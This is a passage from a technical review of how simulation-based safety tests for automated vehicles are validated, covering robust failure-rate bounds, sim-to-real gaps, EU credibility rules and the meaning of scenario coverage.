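The simplest response is sensitivity analysis, which recalculates the estimate under other plausible traffic models. The reweighting step of the bootstrap lets the tester do this with little computation, but only for models close to the original. In the severity example, with runs drawn from a normal distribution centred at 4.5, the weights have infinite variance once the alternative standard deviation exceeds about 1.4, so the tester would need new runs. The analysis also covers only the traffic models that someone thought to try.

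Comparisons between two versions of a policy usually depend less on the assumed traffic than absolute failure rates do. Suppose the old version fails above a severity of 4.5 and the new one above 4.7. Raising the standard deviation of severity from 1 to 1.1 increases both failure rates at least sixfold, but the new version's rate only goes from 38% to 45% of the old version's. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) likewise recommends using driver models calibrated in a driving simulator for relative comparisons more than for absolute values. Comparisons lose this advantage if the versions fail in different situations. For example, a new version that handles cut-ins better but pedestrians worse may be safer than the old one in one city and more dangerous in another.

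Worst-case bounds cover every distribution within a stated distance of the assumed one, rather than a list of alternatives. Ahn, Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation*, use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must be shifted to turn one distribution into another. To construct the worst distribution, one moves the cases closest to failure just over the threshold until the permitted distance is used up. The worst-case failure rate therefore equals the probability, under the assumed distribution, of an enlarged failure region.

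By this measure, a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.1 is 0.1 away from the assumed one. The worst distribution within that distance raises every cut-in with a severity above about 2.65 to 4.5. The resulting bound on the failure rate is 0.4%, about 1,200 times the original estimate and 190 times the rate with a standard deviation of 1.1. Ahn and colleagues prove that the bound becomes looser as failures become rarer. As the distance r to the failure region grows, the worst-case rate falls no faster than about 1/r², while the rate under the assumed normal distribution falls exponentially. Their method calculates the bound efficiently, but they have worked it out only for normal distributions and convex failure regions, which excludes a policy that fails in two separate ways.

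Bounds can be much tighter if they are based on probability ratios, limiting how much more likely situations may become than in the assumed traffic. *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (2019) compares two such measures and finds that Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to large ratios, works better than relative entropy for sufficiently rare events. In the severity example, if the permitted divergence is just large enough to include the standard deviation of 1.1, the Rényi bound is about 40 failures per million, less than twice the true rate of 21.5.

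However, a bound based on ratios does not cover situations to which the model assigns zero probability, since zero multiplied by any finite ratio is still zero. The Wasserstein bound does cover them, which is partly why it is so much higher. With either method, someone has to decide how far real traffic might be from the model, because the mathematics does not determine that distance. A regulator who receives such a bound should therefore ask why that distance was chosen.

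### Near misses and fleet data

Extreme-value models extrapolate from near misses, so they do not need a complete description of traffic. He et al. describe an application to post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. The analyst takes the smallest value in each period of driving, negates these minimums, fits a generalised extreme-value distribution to them, and calculates the probability that the post-encroachment time reaches zero, which means a crash.

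The result depends strongly on a shape parameter, which determines how quickly the tail falls. Suppose the closest encounter each week is typically about 2 seconds, and the fitted distribution has a location of −2 and a scale of 0.3. The probability of a crash in a given week is 0.13% with a shape of 0, 0.6% with a shape of 0.1 and 0.0017% with a shape of −0.1. The highest estimate is about 360 times the lowest, and a few dozen weeks of data cannot show which shape is correct. As He and colleagues also warn, the model's assumptions often do not hold. The model works best when crashes are more extreme versions of near misses. A policy that fails to detect a car because of a reflection may crash without a run of near misses beforehand.

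Once cars are on the road, developers can use their recordings to correct the traffic model. These recordings show how people drive in the city where the cars operate and around this kind of vehicle, which addresses two premises that older recordings cannot test. He and colleagues propose refitting the model to such data, and expect infrequent updates to be enough because most features of traffic change slowly. A developer could also reweight old simulation runs to match the new model, provided that the driving software has not changed. If the software has changed, He and colleagues consider a new assessment necessary, and they know of no effective solution in use for frequent software updates.

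Fleet data improve the model of common events before they improve the model of rare ones. A thousand cars that each meet 20 cut-ins a day would record the 25,000 cut-ins from the severity example in little more than a day, but they would need weeks or months to record many extreme ones. Fleet data also aren't available until the first cars are deployed, so the decision to deploy them has to rely on a traffic model fitted to data from other vehicles, usually with human drivers.

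## Whether simulated results hold in the real world

Even if the assumed traffic is exactly right, the simulated car may not behave like the real one. The campaign's failure rate would then be accurate for the simulated car but could be wrong for the real one.

### Where the errors come from

In the cut-in at 20 metres, the simulated policy keeps 6.7 metres from the car ahead. The table shows how much a modest error in each part of the simulator would reduce that distance.

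| Part of the simulator | What differs on the road | Distance lost |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle dynamics | Worn tyres limit braking to 5 m/s² instead of 6 | 1.7 m |
| Sensors | Low sun delays detection by 0.2 seconds | 2 m |
| Timing | The car's computer takes 0.1 seconds longer to respond | 1 m |
| Other road users | The other car enters the lane 2 m/s slower | 4.7 m |

The first three errors together would leave exactly 2 metres, and so would the fourth alone.

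Errors in a simulation can also cancel out in one test but not in another. Suppose the simulated car reacts 0.12 seconds too late but brakes at 7 m/s² instead of 6. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, it keeps a gap of 6.7 metres, the same as the real car, so comparing the two reveals no error. But if a car cuts in 28 metres ahead at a closing speed of 15 m/s, the simulated car keeps 2.6 metres and passes, while the real one keeps 1.8 and fails. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), the European Commission's guidance for manufacturers, therefore recommends validating each model separately as well as the whole simulation.

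Sensor errors are especially hard to judge when the perception system is learned. A neural network recognizes cars only by the pixel patterns that separated them from the background in its training images, and these may include fine texture. It may therefore be affected by paint that is too smooth or edges that are too sharp in a computer-generated car, which a person would ignore. The taxiing network that Julian and colleagues tested was similarly sensitive to small changes in brightness.

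Rendering artefacts can mislead the tester in either direction. The detector may miss a simulated car that it would recognise on the road, or it may find the simulated car too easily because the image has no dirt, glare or camera noise. The second error is more dangerous because it produces a pass, which testers are unlikely to investigate.

Many simulators do not use images. Ciuffo and colleagues describe low-fidelity sensor models, which give the driving software the true positions of nearby objects, and medium-fidelity models, which add a chance of missing an object or reporting a false one. Tests that use true positions cannot reveal a detector failure, however many are run. Adding misses lets testers see how the policy responds to them, but the testers choose how often the misses occur.

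### Repeating simulated cases on a track

The most direct check is to repeat simulated cases with a real car. Fremont and colleagues did this in 2020 with pedestrian scenarios written in Scenic. Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and 93.3% of the safe cases were also safe there. A simulated failure was therefore useful evidence, but not proof, that the real car would fail.

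Percentages from track tests are often imprecise because each run takes so much work that testers do only a few. For example, five unsafe results in eight runs give a rate of 62.5%, but they are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 24% to 91%. The few laps that a real Lincoln drove in the Michigan tests have the same limitation.

For a campaign that found no failures, the reliability of simulated passes matters most. Every cut-in that fails on the road either fails in the simulator too or passes there, so

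real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + share of simulated passes that fail on the road.

Suppose 3,000 random cut-ins pass in simulation, which limits the first term to 0.1%. The tester then repeats 20 of them, chosen at random, on a track that reproduces road conditions, and all 20 pass. This limits the second term to only 14%. Reducing it to 0.1% would take 3,000 track tests, which would make the simulation unnecessary. Simulation can replace physical tests only if the tester has another reason to trust it, such as well-understood physics or a measured correlation with real results.

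### The same test in two simulators

Comparing two simulators takes much less effort than testing on a track. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) reports newer figures than the comparison of PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. The researchers ran 592 scenarios in both a simple and a detailed simulator, using two driving systems, the complete driving stack Autoware Mini and the motion planner FrenetiX. The simple simulators simplify vehicle motion, and the one for Autoware Mini also supplies the true positions of obstacles. The detailed simulator for Autoware Mini, CARLA, simulates lidar and fuller physics.

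The simulators produced the same pass-or-fail result in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other. The breakdown below follows from the paper's figures on how often passes and failures recurred.

| Verdict | System with 78.5% agreement | System with 62.3% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 76.8% | 60.5% |
| Both fail | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Only the simple simulator reports a failure | 16.6% | 24.5% |
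| Only the detailed simulator reports a failure | 5.0% | 13.4% |

The paper's text and a footnote identify the systems differently. The text also describes missed failures as more common than false alarms, but the footnote's figures imply the opposite.

Only 9.3% of the simple simulator's failures recurred in the detailed one for the first system, and 6.5% for the second. The agreement rates are fairly high mainly because most scenarios pass in both simulators. If the verdicts were unrelated but each simulator reported failures as often as it did here, they would still agree in 77% of scenarios for the first system and 67% for the second. A pass in the simple simulator was almost no help in predicting the result in the detailed one. For the first system, the detailed simulator passed 94% of the scenarios that the simple one had passed, compared with 93% of all scenarios.

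These scenarios came partly from a search for failures, so the percentages do not describe ordinary traffic. The detailed simulator also differs from a real car.

A search that uses only the simple simulator can also miss failures. For Autoware Mini, Sorokin and colleagues searched for cut-ins in which the time to collision fell below half a second. The search in the simple simulator tried 3,675 cut-ins and found no failures that also occurred in CARLA. A search directly in CARLA found 772 failures in 1,920 cut-ins.

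The same simulated test can also give different results on different runs. If the driving software and the simulated world run as separate processes on a busy computer, a message may arrive one step late. Sorokin and colleagues ran CARLA in steps of 0.15 seconds. A gap closing at 10 m/s shrinks by 1.5 metres in that time, so a delay of one step could turn a pass with 2.7 metres left into a failure with 1.2 metres left.

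Automated searches tend to collect failures that happen by chance. If a search tries 1,000 scenarios that normally pass, and each has a 1% chance of failing by accident, it will report about ten failures, and most of those scenarios will pass when the tester runs them again. Reporting that a scenario failed in, say, seven of ten runs is more informative than giving a single pass or fail result.

### Many cheap runs and a few accurate ones

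Multi-fidelity testing combines many runs in a simple simulator that needs little compute with a few runs in a detailed, more accurate one or on a track. Sorokin and colleagues propose SimFusion, which trains a classifier on scenarios run in both simulators. The classifier uses parameters such as speed and gap to predict whether the two simulators will agree on a new scenario. The scenario runs in the simple simulator if the predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8, and in the detailed one otherwise.

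SimFusion found on average 2.1 times as many failures as an equally long search using only the detailed simulator, counting only failures that the detailed simulator confirmed. It found only 17% more for Autoware and 22% more for FrenetiX than a search that chose between simulators at random, so much of the gain seems to come from using the faster, simpler simulator at all. The researchers rechecked a sample of passes from the simple simulator in the detailed one. In Autoware's pedestrian scenario, 20% of them turned out to be failures, and for FrenetiX 16% did. SimFusion is therefore useful for finding failures, but passes from its simple simulator are unreliable.

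To estimate an average, testers can use control variates, a method that corrects a small number of real tests with the help of many simulated ones:

estimate = average of n real results + β × (average of k further simulated results − average of the n matching simulated results).

Suppose 20 random cut-ins on a track leave an average gap of 6.0 metres. In simulation, the same 20 leave an average of 6.8 metres, and 1,000 others leave 7.5. The 20 were evidently harder than average, so with β = 0.9 the estimate rises to 6.0 + 0.9 × (7.5 − 6.8) ≈ 6.6 metres. If the simulator always overstates the gap by 0.8 metres, the estimate is still correct, because the subtraction removes any constant error.

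With the best choice of β, the variance of the estimate is

(σ²/n) × (1 − ρ² × k/(n + k)),

where σ² is the variance of the real results and ρ is their correlation with the simulated ones. If k is very large and ρ is 0.9, 19 track tests are as precise as 100 would be without simulation. If ρ is 0.5, it takes 75. The verdicts in the table above have correlations of only about 0.05 and −0.14, which would save at most 2% of the accurate runs. Distances may correlate better than verdicts, but a good correlation in ordinary runs doesn't show that the simulator predicts failures. If none of the 20 track tests fails, they contain no information about this.

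*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) adapts the formula to search for failures. A neural network trained on the accurate tests so far predicts the results of untested scenarios, and the method corrects these predictions using less accurate runs of similar scenarios. It then selects scenarios that will probably fail and that differ from those already tested. In one experiment, on a four-legged robot, the less accurate runs were up to 2,000 runs in a physics simulator. Across four tasks, the method found up to twice as many failures as the alternatives with the same number of accurate tests. Because the formula uses predictions instead of real measurements, its output helps to choose tests but is not an unbiased estimate of risk.

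### Replay, reconstruction and learned simulators

Replaying a recording avoids rendering artefacts because the images are real. Ciuffo and colleagues describe replay as a way to assess perception accurately, but the images and recorded traffic do not change when the policy departs from the original drive.

Simulated drivers that react to the policy solve part of this problem, but they rely on a model of human behaviour that may be wrong. In one task, Parashar and colleagues treat replay as the biased source that is easier to run, and closed-loop simulation as the target. Even a perfect match between the two would show only that replay predicts results in the simulator, not that it predicts results on the road.

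Neural reconstruction fits a three-dimensional scene to recorded images so that software can render it from new positions. Views near the camera's original path are based on real images, but views further away include surfaces that no camera recorded. The software has to fill these in, and the detector may react to errors in those surfaces.

A learned world model is a neural network that predicts the next images from earlier ones and the car's actions. Its training data may include very few collisions, because ordinary recordings contain hardly any. If the policy brakes too late, the model might show the car ahead speeding up just in time to avoid a crash, so the policy would pass a test it should have failed.

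Realistic-looking video is weak evidence that a simulator is valid. A better test is to run the same detector on real and simulated versions of one scene. This can be done with KITTI, a set of recorded drives, and its synthetic copy Virtual KITTI, which Parashar and colleagues use as one of their pairs. The comparison has to cover individual cases as well as totals. Suppose a detector misses 40 of 1,000 real cars and 40 of their 1,000 simulated copies, but only two of the missed cars are the same, about what chance would produce. The simulator then reproduces the miss rate, but its results don't predict which real cars the detector will miss.

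The European guidance grades simulations from 0 to 3 by how they are built. Models that fit data without representing the underlying physics get the lowest grade because they are usable only within the range of those data. A world model trained only on recordings would seem to belong in that grade, and crashes are rare in its training data.

### The credibility assessment

EU Regulation 2022/1426, published on EUR-Lex, sets out how a manufacturer must justify the use of simulation when it applies for approval of an automated driving system. For the cut-in, the main steps might look like this:

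1. **Management.** The manufacturer stores every version of the simulator used for the approval, links each result to a version, and documents the training of the people who validate and use it.
2. **Analysis.** It states what the simulation is for, what it assumes (dry asphalt, for instance), where its limits lie and how much difference from reality is acceptable.
3. **Verification.** It checks that the software solves its own equations correctly. Halving the time step should hardly change the final gap. A sensitivity analysis then identifies the parameters that matter most: 0.1 seconds of extra delay costs 1 metre, and 10% weaker braking costs 0.9.
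4. **Validation.** It compares simulated and real tests on chosen measures, such as the detection rate or the moment when braking begins, and shows that the differences stay within the stated limits.
5. **Uncertainty.** It works out how errors in the inputs and models affect the result, and adds a safety margin. If the delay and braking errors from step 3 are independent, they combine to about 1.4 metres, so the policy should keep 3.4 metres in simulation to support a claim of 2.

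The resulting "envelope" defines where the simulation may support the assessment. The approval authority reviews the documents and may run its own physical tests.

The regulation does not specify how closely simulation and reality must agree. Ciuffo and colleagues argue that no meaningful set of thresholds could cover every simulator. They suggest rating each part of the assessment and requiring more evidence when approval depends heavily on simulation. The highest of the five validation levels requires every output to agree with the real system across its full range of operation.

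One suggested validation method, a statistical test, needs care because it can start by assuming that the simulator is accurate and reject that assumption only if the data clearly disagree. With three track runs that vary by about a metre, a simulator that is wrong by a metre would usually pass, and with fewer runs it would pass even more easily. It is safer to require the measured difference between simulated and real results, including its uncertainty, to lie within a tolerance stated in advance.

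Draft United Nations rules would similarly require manufacturers to demonstrate the credibility of track and road tests as well as simulation, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. This makes sense because a dummy car may appear different on radar from a real one. Details of the wider use of virtual tests in vehicle rules are still under discussion. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* reports that a May 2026 workshop listed uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels among the points that need agreement.

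### From ordinary cases to rare ones

The EU regulation calls for enough validation scenarios for the simulator to "perform in the same manner in scenarios outside of the validation scope". Ciuffo and colleagues are more cautious, noting that validation cannot guarantee accuracy over an unlimited range. They ask manufacturers to state whether the intended use involves no extrapolation, some extrapolation, or only extrapolation. They also advise against validating a model with the scenarios used to calibrate it.

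How far a tester can extrapolate depends on which part of the simulator is being tested. The distance needed to remove a speed difference by braking grows with the square of that difference, so tests at 10 m/s support predictions at 15 m/s as long as the tyres grip in the same way. They may not during hard braking on a wet road, because a sliding tyre behaves differently from a gripping one. The tester knows to check for this, and a few braking tests on a wet track would show where the model stops working.

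No comparable law relates a detector's responses to different images. In the earlier example, a reflection hid cars that entered between 40 and 41 metres ahead. If the renderer doesn't reproduce that reflection, the simulated policy will pass at 40.5 metres every time, and validation at 20, 30 and 50 metres won't reveal the error. Validation in ordinary cases is therefore a reasonable basis for simulating rare braking manoeuvres within known physical limits, but a poor one for simulating rare perception failures.

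Testers can learn more by staging unusual conditions than by repeating ordinary ones. For example, they can wet the track, place a strong lamp low in front of the camera and pull a dummy car into the lane 16 metres ahead, a distance at which the policy passes the simulated test with only 0.7 metres to spare. Such tests show whether the simulator correctly predicts close results under difficult conditions. They do not measure how often a simulated pass is wrong, because the testers chose the cases.

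## What a claim of coverage means

Developers who report a test campaign without failures often add that the tests covered the operational design domain (ODD). They say this to justify extending their results from tested cases to untested ones. Coverage is the degree to which a set of tests represents a stated space, so a figure such as 95% is meaningless unless the tester names the space and the measure. Testers use the word "coverage" for at least four different claims.

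| Claim | What it licenses if every test passes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The catalogue contains every relevant type of scenario | The policy has passed at least one case of every type | All other cases of each type |
| The tests fill the parameter space of each type | The policy passes throughout the stated ranges, if nearby cases give similar results | Types outside the catalogue, and parameters that the tester held fixed |
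| The tests exercise every required behaviour | The policy can do each thing it has to do, in the conditions tested | How reliably it does so, and in which other conditions |
| The tests represent real exposure | An upper limit on the failure rate in traffic | Failures too rare for the number of runs |

A campaign can satisfy one of these claims and not the others. A random sample of motorway traffic represents real exposure but may contain no cut-in at roadworks in low sun. A grid of evenly spaced cut-ins fills the parameter space, but it has far too many short gaps to represent real traffic.

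Zhang and colleagues add two more ambitious meanings of coverage: the share of all critical scenarios that a search has found, and the share of all the system's weaknesses and their triggers that it has found. Nobody can calculate either share directly, because the totals are unknown.

### Every type of scenario

Experts who compile a catalogue of scenario types from crash records, recordings and hazard analysis may miss a type, however careful they are. *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) treats this as the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random stickers a collector must buy to complete an album. Each sticker is a recorded scenario, and each picture in the album is a scenario type.

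Suppose an ODD has 100 types, and a car meets each one independently, on average once per 100,000 km. After d kilometres, the chance that a particular type has not yet appeared is e^(−d/100,000). The chance that all 100 have appeared is

(1 − e^(−d/100,000))¹⁰⁰.

This reaches 95% at about 760,000 km. The answer changes with the assumptions:

| Assumed traffic | Distance for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
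| 100 types, each met once per 100,000 km | 760,000 km |
| 1,000 types, each met once per 100,000 km | 990,000 km |
| 99 types met once per 100,000 km, one met once per million km | 3 million km |
| 100 types, each met once per million km | 7.6 million km |

The number of recorded scenarios needed to see every type depends much more on how rare the types are than on how many there are, and the tester knows neither. Hauer and colleagues therefore add a hypothetical undiscovered type that makes up a share p of all scenarios, and simulate how many recorded scenarios it takes to see every type, including the new one. For p = 0.001 and 95% confidence, it takes 2,991 with 15 known types and 3,001 with 45. Both are close to the 3,000 given by the 3/n rule, because the hypothetical type is much rarer than the known ones and takes longest to appear.

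In another example from Hauer and colleagues, a developer has 50,000 recorded scenarios and needs 46,561 to be 99% confident of seeing any type with a frequency of at least 1 in 10,000. The calculation shows that a type of that frequency would have had a 99% chance of appearing in the recordings. Hauer and colleagues conclude that, with 99% probability, no such type is missing, which does not strictly follow. The tester also has to choose p, which they concede is difficult.

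The result also depends on how fine the traffic categories are, because finer categories are rarer. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, trained a neural network to sort scenarios from the German highD motorway recordings into categories. With p = 0.001, they needed 3,853 scenarios to call a set of 64 categories complete, 29,986 for 128 categories and 35,773 for 253. Their training data contained 9,841 scenarios, which would be enough to call the set of 64 complete, but not the set of 128. They found no reliable way to choose the number of categories. They had also balanced the data so that left lane changes, right lane changes and staying in lane were about equally common, so the category frequencies are not those of real traffic.

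Sorting millions of clips by hand is impractical. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) trains a vision-language model on human labels to recognise 95 types of conflict, then trains a smaller network to reproduce that model's labels from data the car's perception system already computes. Labelling errors can inflate coverage. If a conflict never occurs in 10,000 clips but the network wrongly detects it in 0.1% of them, the developer will count ten examples of it.

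### Coverage as a percentage

In 2015, Alexander, Hawkins and Rae proposed "situation coverage", the share of a defined set of situations that the tests have included. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) explain in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* that such a measure should be a percentage, and that 100% should be achievable in practice. The number of kilometres driven is not a percentage, and the number of failures found cannot be converted to one because the total number of failures is unknown. Requiring that 100% be achievable favours broad categories, because no tester can run every concrete scenario.

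De Gelder and colleagues propose four measures and try them on highD. The tag-based one checks whether each category of scenario occurs often enough with each relevant feature. If N is the number of scenarios with a given category and tag, and the tester wants at least n of each, then

coverage = average of min(n, N)/n over all combinations of category and tag.

The ten scenario categories include cut-ins, and the 18 tags include "truck" and "vehicle in the left lane". All 180 combinations of a category and a tag occur at least ten times, so coverage is 100% for n = 10. For n = 100, the counts give a coverage of about 97%. The scarce combinations mostly involve the test vehicle changing lanes while another vehicle is alongside or also changing lanes. None of the tags describes the weather, so coverage could be 100% even if no recordings were made in the rain.

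The other three are measures of how much of the recorded driving the categories describe. The time-based measure is the share of moments that belong to at least one scenario. It was about 75%, and de Gelder and colleagues note that adding the category "no leading vehicle" would raise it to 100%. The actor-based measure is the share of nearby vehicles that play a main part in some scenario, and a stricter version includes only those that do so the whole time they are nearby. Both versions fell sharply when the researchers included vehicles in other lanes or behind.

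These measures are useful for finding gaps in a database, but they are weak evidence of safety because a developer can raise the percentage by adding a vague category, and they don't require the policy to have driven in any of the recorded scenarios.

### The parameter space of each type

*Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) defines coverage as the verified volume of the scenario space divided by its total volume. A single concrete scenario has no volume, so coverage stays at zero unless each scenario is taken to represent the region around it.

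The ratio also depends on how the tester expresses the parameters. If the tester verifies gaps from 15 to 50 metres out of a range of 5 to 50, coverage is 78%. The same cut-ins make up only 26% of the range if the tester uses the inverse of the gap, as some traffic models do. In both cases, the unverified gaps are the shortest ones, where the policy is most likely to fail.

The simplest way to cover the parameter space is to test every point on a grid. With ten values per parameter, two parameters require 100 tests and ten parameters require ten billion, which would take about 19,000 years of computing at one minute per test.

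Combinatorial testing needs far fewer tests than trying every combination of all the parameters. It requires only that every combination of values of any two parameters (or any three, and so on) appear in at least one test. For pairs, ten parameters with ten values each need at least 100 tests, and a standard construction uses 121. These are enough to expose every failure if each failure depends on at most two parameters. But 121 tests contain at most 12% of the combinations of three values, so they would probably miss a failure that occurs only with low sun, a silver car and a wet road together.

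Zhong and colleagues describe a method that uses combinatorial testing for discrete parameters and Halton sampling for continuous ones. A Halton sequence spreads its points evenly and gives every parameter a new value in each test, whereas a grid of 100 cut-in tests that combines ten gaps with ten closing speeds covers only ten different gaps. The method then varies the runs that came closest to a collision.

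All these schemes need some reason to believe that a tested case stands for its neighbours. One possible reason is bounded sensitivity. If the margin by which a run passes changes by at most L for each unit of change in a parameter, then a run that passes with margin m clears every case within a distance of

m/L.

With an L of 1, the cut-in at 20 metres, which passes by 4.7 metres, rules out failures at gaps down to 15.3 metres. For closing speed, L is at most 3 metres of margin per m/s, so the same run also rules out failures at closing speeds up to 11.6 m/s when the gap is 20 metres. A run that passes by 10 centimetres rules out failures only at gaps up to 10 centimetres shorter, so tests have to be densest near the boundary between passing and failing.

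Large parameter spaces are impractical to cover even when sensitivity is bounded. Even if every run ruled out failures within a twentieth of each parameter's range on either side of the tested value, covering ten parameters would still take ten billion tests.

For a neural controller, L is rarely known. An engineer can calculate an upper limit for the network by taking the most that each layer can stretch a difference between two inputs and multiplying these factors together, but the limit is usually far too high. Ten layers that each at most double a difference give a limit of 1,024. In closed-loop simulation, differences can also grow over time. If each step can enlarge a difference by 10%, 200 steps can enlarge it 190 million times, and a margin of 4.7 metres then rules out failure in almost none of the scenarios near the tested one. If the detector either reports a car or does not, the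 margin can jump between nearly identical scenarios, in which case no finite L exists.

Estimating L from the tests themselves is circular. In the earlier example, a reflection hides cars that enter between 40 and 41 metres ahead. Tests at 39 and 42 metres would suggest that L is 1. The run at 39 metres passes by 23.7 metres, so with that estimate the whole failing band would appear safe.

Such narrow failures do occur. Liu and colleagues report that the fault that left the Autoware driving system stuck in a roundabout in the Michigan tests appeared only when the other car was in a specific position relative to Autoware's car. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) warns that critical cases may form several separate regions. A tester who misses one of these regions can't claim to have tested all critical cases.

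*DiCriTest* (2025) divides the parameter space into cells and counts the tests in each. It runs further tests in empty cells and in cells next to those where critical scenarios have occurred, assuming that neighbouring cells have similar risk. This is a sensible way to decide where to test next, but three passed tests in a cell do not show that the rest of the cell is safe.

In *Scenario Space Exploration with Guaranteed Criticality Coverage*, Hungar derives a criterion for when a finite selection of tests is sufficient. The criterion requires assumptions about the system's inner workings and about how to measure the safety of a traffic situation. For a learned controller, the assumptions about inner workings are the hardest to defend.

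### The Michigan confidence formula

The Michigan competency test, in which Autoware passed 6 of 14 skills, relies on a similar assumption about neighbours. Liu and colleagues assume that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones. They give each case c a risk δ(c), based on how hard the car must brake to avoid a collision. A pass then clears a neighbourhood of radius

γ(c) = 1/δ(c),

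so an easy case clears more than a hard one. After n passes, the confidence is

Conf(n) = 1 − ∫ P(failure at c, given the n passes) × q(c) dc,

where the weight q(c) is proportional to the radius. The testers choose enough cases to reach a target, here 95%. For cut-ins this took 36 cases.

The result depends almost entirely on the assumed chance of a failure near a passed case, which Liu and colleagues set to zero. As printed, the integral covers only the neighbourhoods of passed cases, so a single pass would give 100% confidence. The formula makes more sense if the integral covers the whole range and every case outside the neighbourhoods counts as a failure. The confidence is then the weighted share of the range that the neighbourhoods fill.

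Even on that reading, testing could reach 95% while leaving out many hard cases, because easy ones carry the most weight. Suppose low-, medium- and high-risk cases fill equal areas, have risks of 1, 2 and 4, and are weighted in inverse proportion to risk. Leaving a third of the high-risk area untested would then lower confidence by less than 5 percentage points.

If the 36 cut-ins were a random sample, passing all of them would show, with 95% confidence, that the controller fails in at most about 8% of cut-ins. Any stronger conclusion depends on the neighbourhood assumption.

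Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) found evidence against that assumption in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*. They tested eight driving systems at merges, lane changes and junctions, varying the distances to an approaching car and to the car ahead. A system that passes with both cars close should also pass with both further away. All four end-to-end learned systems broke this rule in at least one type of scenario, failing an easier case after passing a harder one in 1.7% to 7.3% of tests. Of the four modular systems, only Apollo did so, in 3.9% of lane-change tests.

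The four learned systems are research models, and commercial ones may behave more consistently. But these failures occurred among the easier cases, where the Michigan formula assumes that each passed test covers the most other cases. Li and colleagues also cite tests in which a system passed one case and failed another that differed only in its orientation on the map.

### Every required behaviour

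Shinde and colleagues define a competency as a behaviour performed in stated conditions and judged by stated criteria. For the behaviour of changing lanes, one competency is changing lanes in rain at 105 km/h with a target gap of two seconds. Testing every behaviour is therefore a much smaller task than testing every competency. Their 21 behaviours, in four kinds of weather, three kinds of light and five types of road, would make 1,260 combinations even without varying the gap or speed.

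Liu and colleagues support their choice of 14 skills with crash statistics. The skills match the types of crash (head-on, angle, rear-end, sideswipe and pedestrian) that made up 63.3% of all reported crashes in Washtenaw County, Michigan, in 2021. The tests may cover a smaller share, because crashes of the same type can happen under different conditions. For example, a car that passes the test for following another car in daylight may still rear-end one in fog. The statistics also describe crashes of human drivers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the 14 skills may not represent the whole ODD.

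A test exercises a behaviour only if the policy has to perform it. Hauer and colleagues describe a lane-change test in which one version of a system moves into a gap that is too small. The next version keeps longer distances and stays in its lane, so the test no longer checks how it changes lanes.

Li and colleagues call a test that a car passes by luck a false acceptance. Suppose two cars approach a merge at the same speed, and a collision is possible only if both are within 5 metres of the merge point at once. If their distances to that point differ by more than 10 metres, they will miss each other even if the test car ignores the other car. Li and colleagues recommend using only cases that the car would fail unless it changed its speed. A behaviour count that includes the other cases overstates what the tests have exercised.

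### Real exposure

*A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) compares simulated traffic with recorded traffic. It turns each scene into a graph whose nodes are road users and whose edges record who is following, beside or facing whom. A program then searches the graphs for 18 common patterns, such as a cut-in or a platoon. Overall, the patterns covered 62% of the road users.

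They applied this to 2,050 scenes of random traffic in the CARLA simulator and 17,000 recorded scenes from Argoverse 2.

| Pattern | Recorded scenes | Simulated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| One car following another, with no one else nearby | 31.8% | 42.3% |
| Car ahead leaves the lane at a junction | 8.2% | 0.3% |
| Following and overtaking in the same scene | 15.2% | 1.8% |

The simulation contains all three patterns, so a check of scenario types would find none missing, but the simulation does not represent the recorded traffic. A tester could correct for this by giving a weight of about 27 to each simulated car that leaves its lane at a junction, but the correction would depend on about six scenes. The Argoverse clips are not a random sample of traffic either.

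Mühlenstädt and Bause also trained a neural network to describe each scene by 192 numbers, so that similar scenes lie close together. A tester can then look for recorded scenes with no simulated scene nearby, without defining patterns in advance. But the training determines which scenes count as similar. The network learned to treat a scene as the same after small random changes to its speeds and distances and the removal of about a tenth of its edges, any of which might represent the car that cuts in.

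### Failure rates and what remains unseen

Li and colleagues complain that some studies report failure rates without any statistical indicator of whether the rates reflect real driving. The CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking of driving systems, adds up failures in easy, critical and impossible cases without relating the number of each kind of case to how often it occurs in traffic.

Another error is to count similar failures separately. The test generator DoppelTest produced 330 scenarios, and 52 of them ended in accidents. Only four of those accidents were distinct, and the rest differed only in objects that should not have affected the driving. Some failures also have nothing to do with the system under test. With one method of generating scenarios, the simulated traffic was to blame for all 1,109 accidents.

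Estimating what the tests have not yet revealed would partly answer this criticism. Suppose a tester fixes a catalogue of scenario types and then classifies 3,000 new, randomly recorded scenarios. If all of them fit existing types, the 3/n rule limits the combined share of all missing types to 0.1%, however many there are.

If new types keep appearing, the tester can use the Good–Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

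share of traffic that belongs to unseen types ≈ (number of types seen exactly once)/n.

It works because a type with probability p has a chance of n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ of appearing exactly once in n scenarios. Dividing by n leaves p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the chance that the type stays unseen for n − 1 scenarios and then appears in the next. Summing over all types gives the chance that the next scenario is of a new type. The tester does not have to assume how many types exist or how rare they are.

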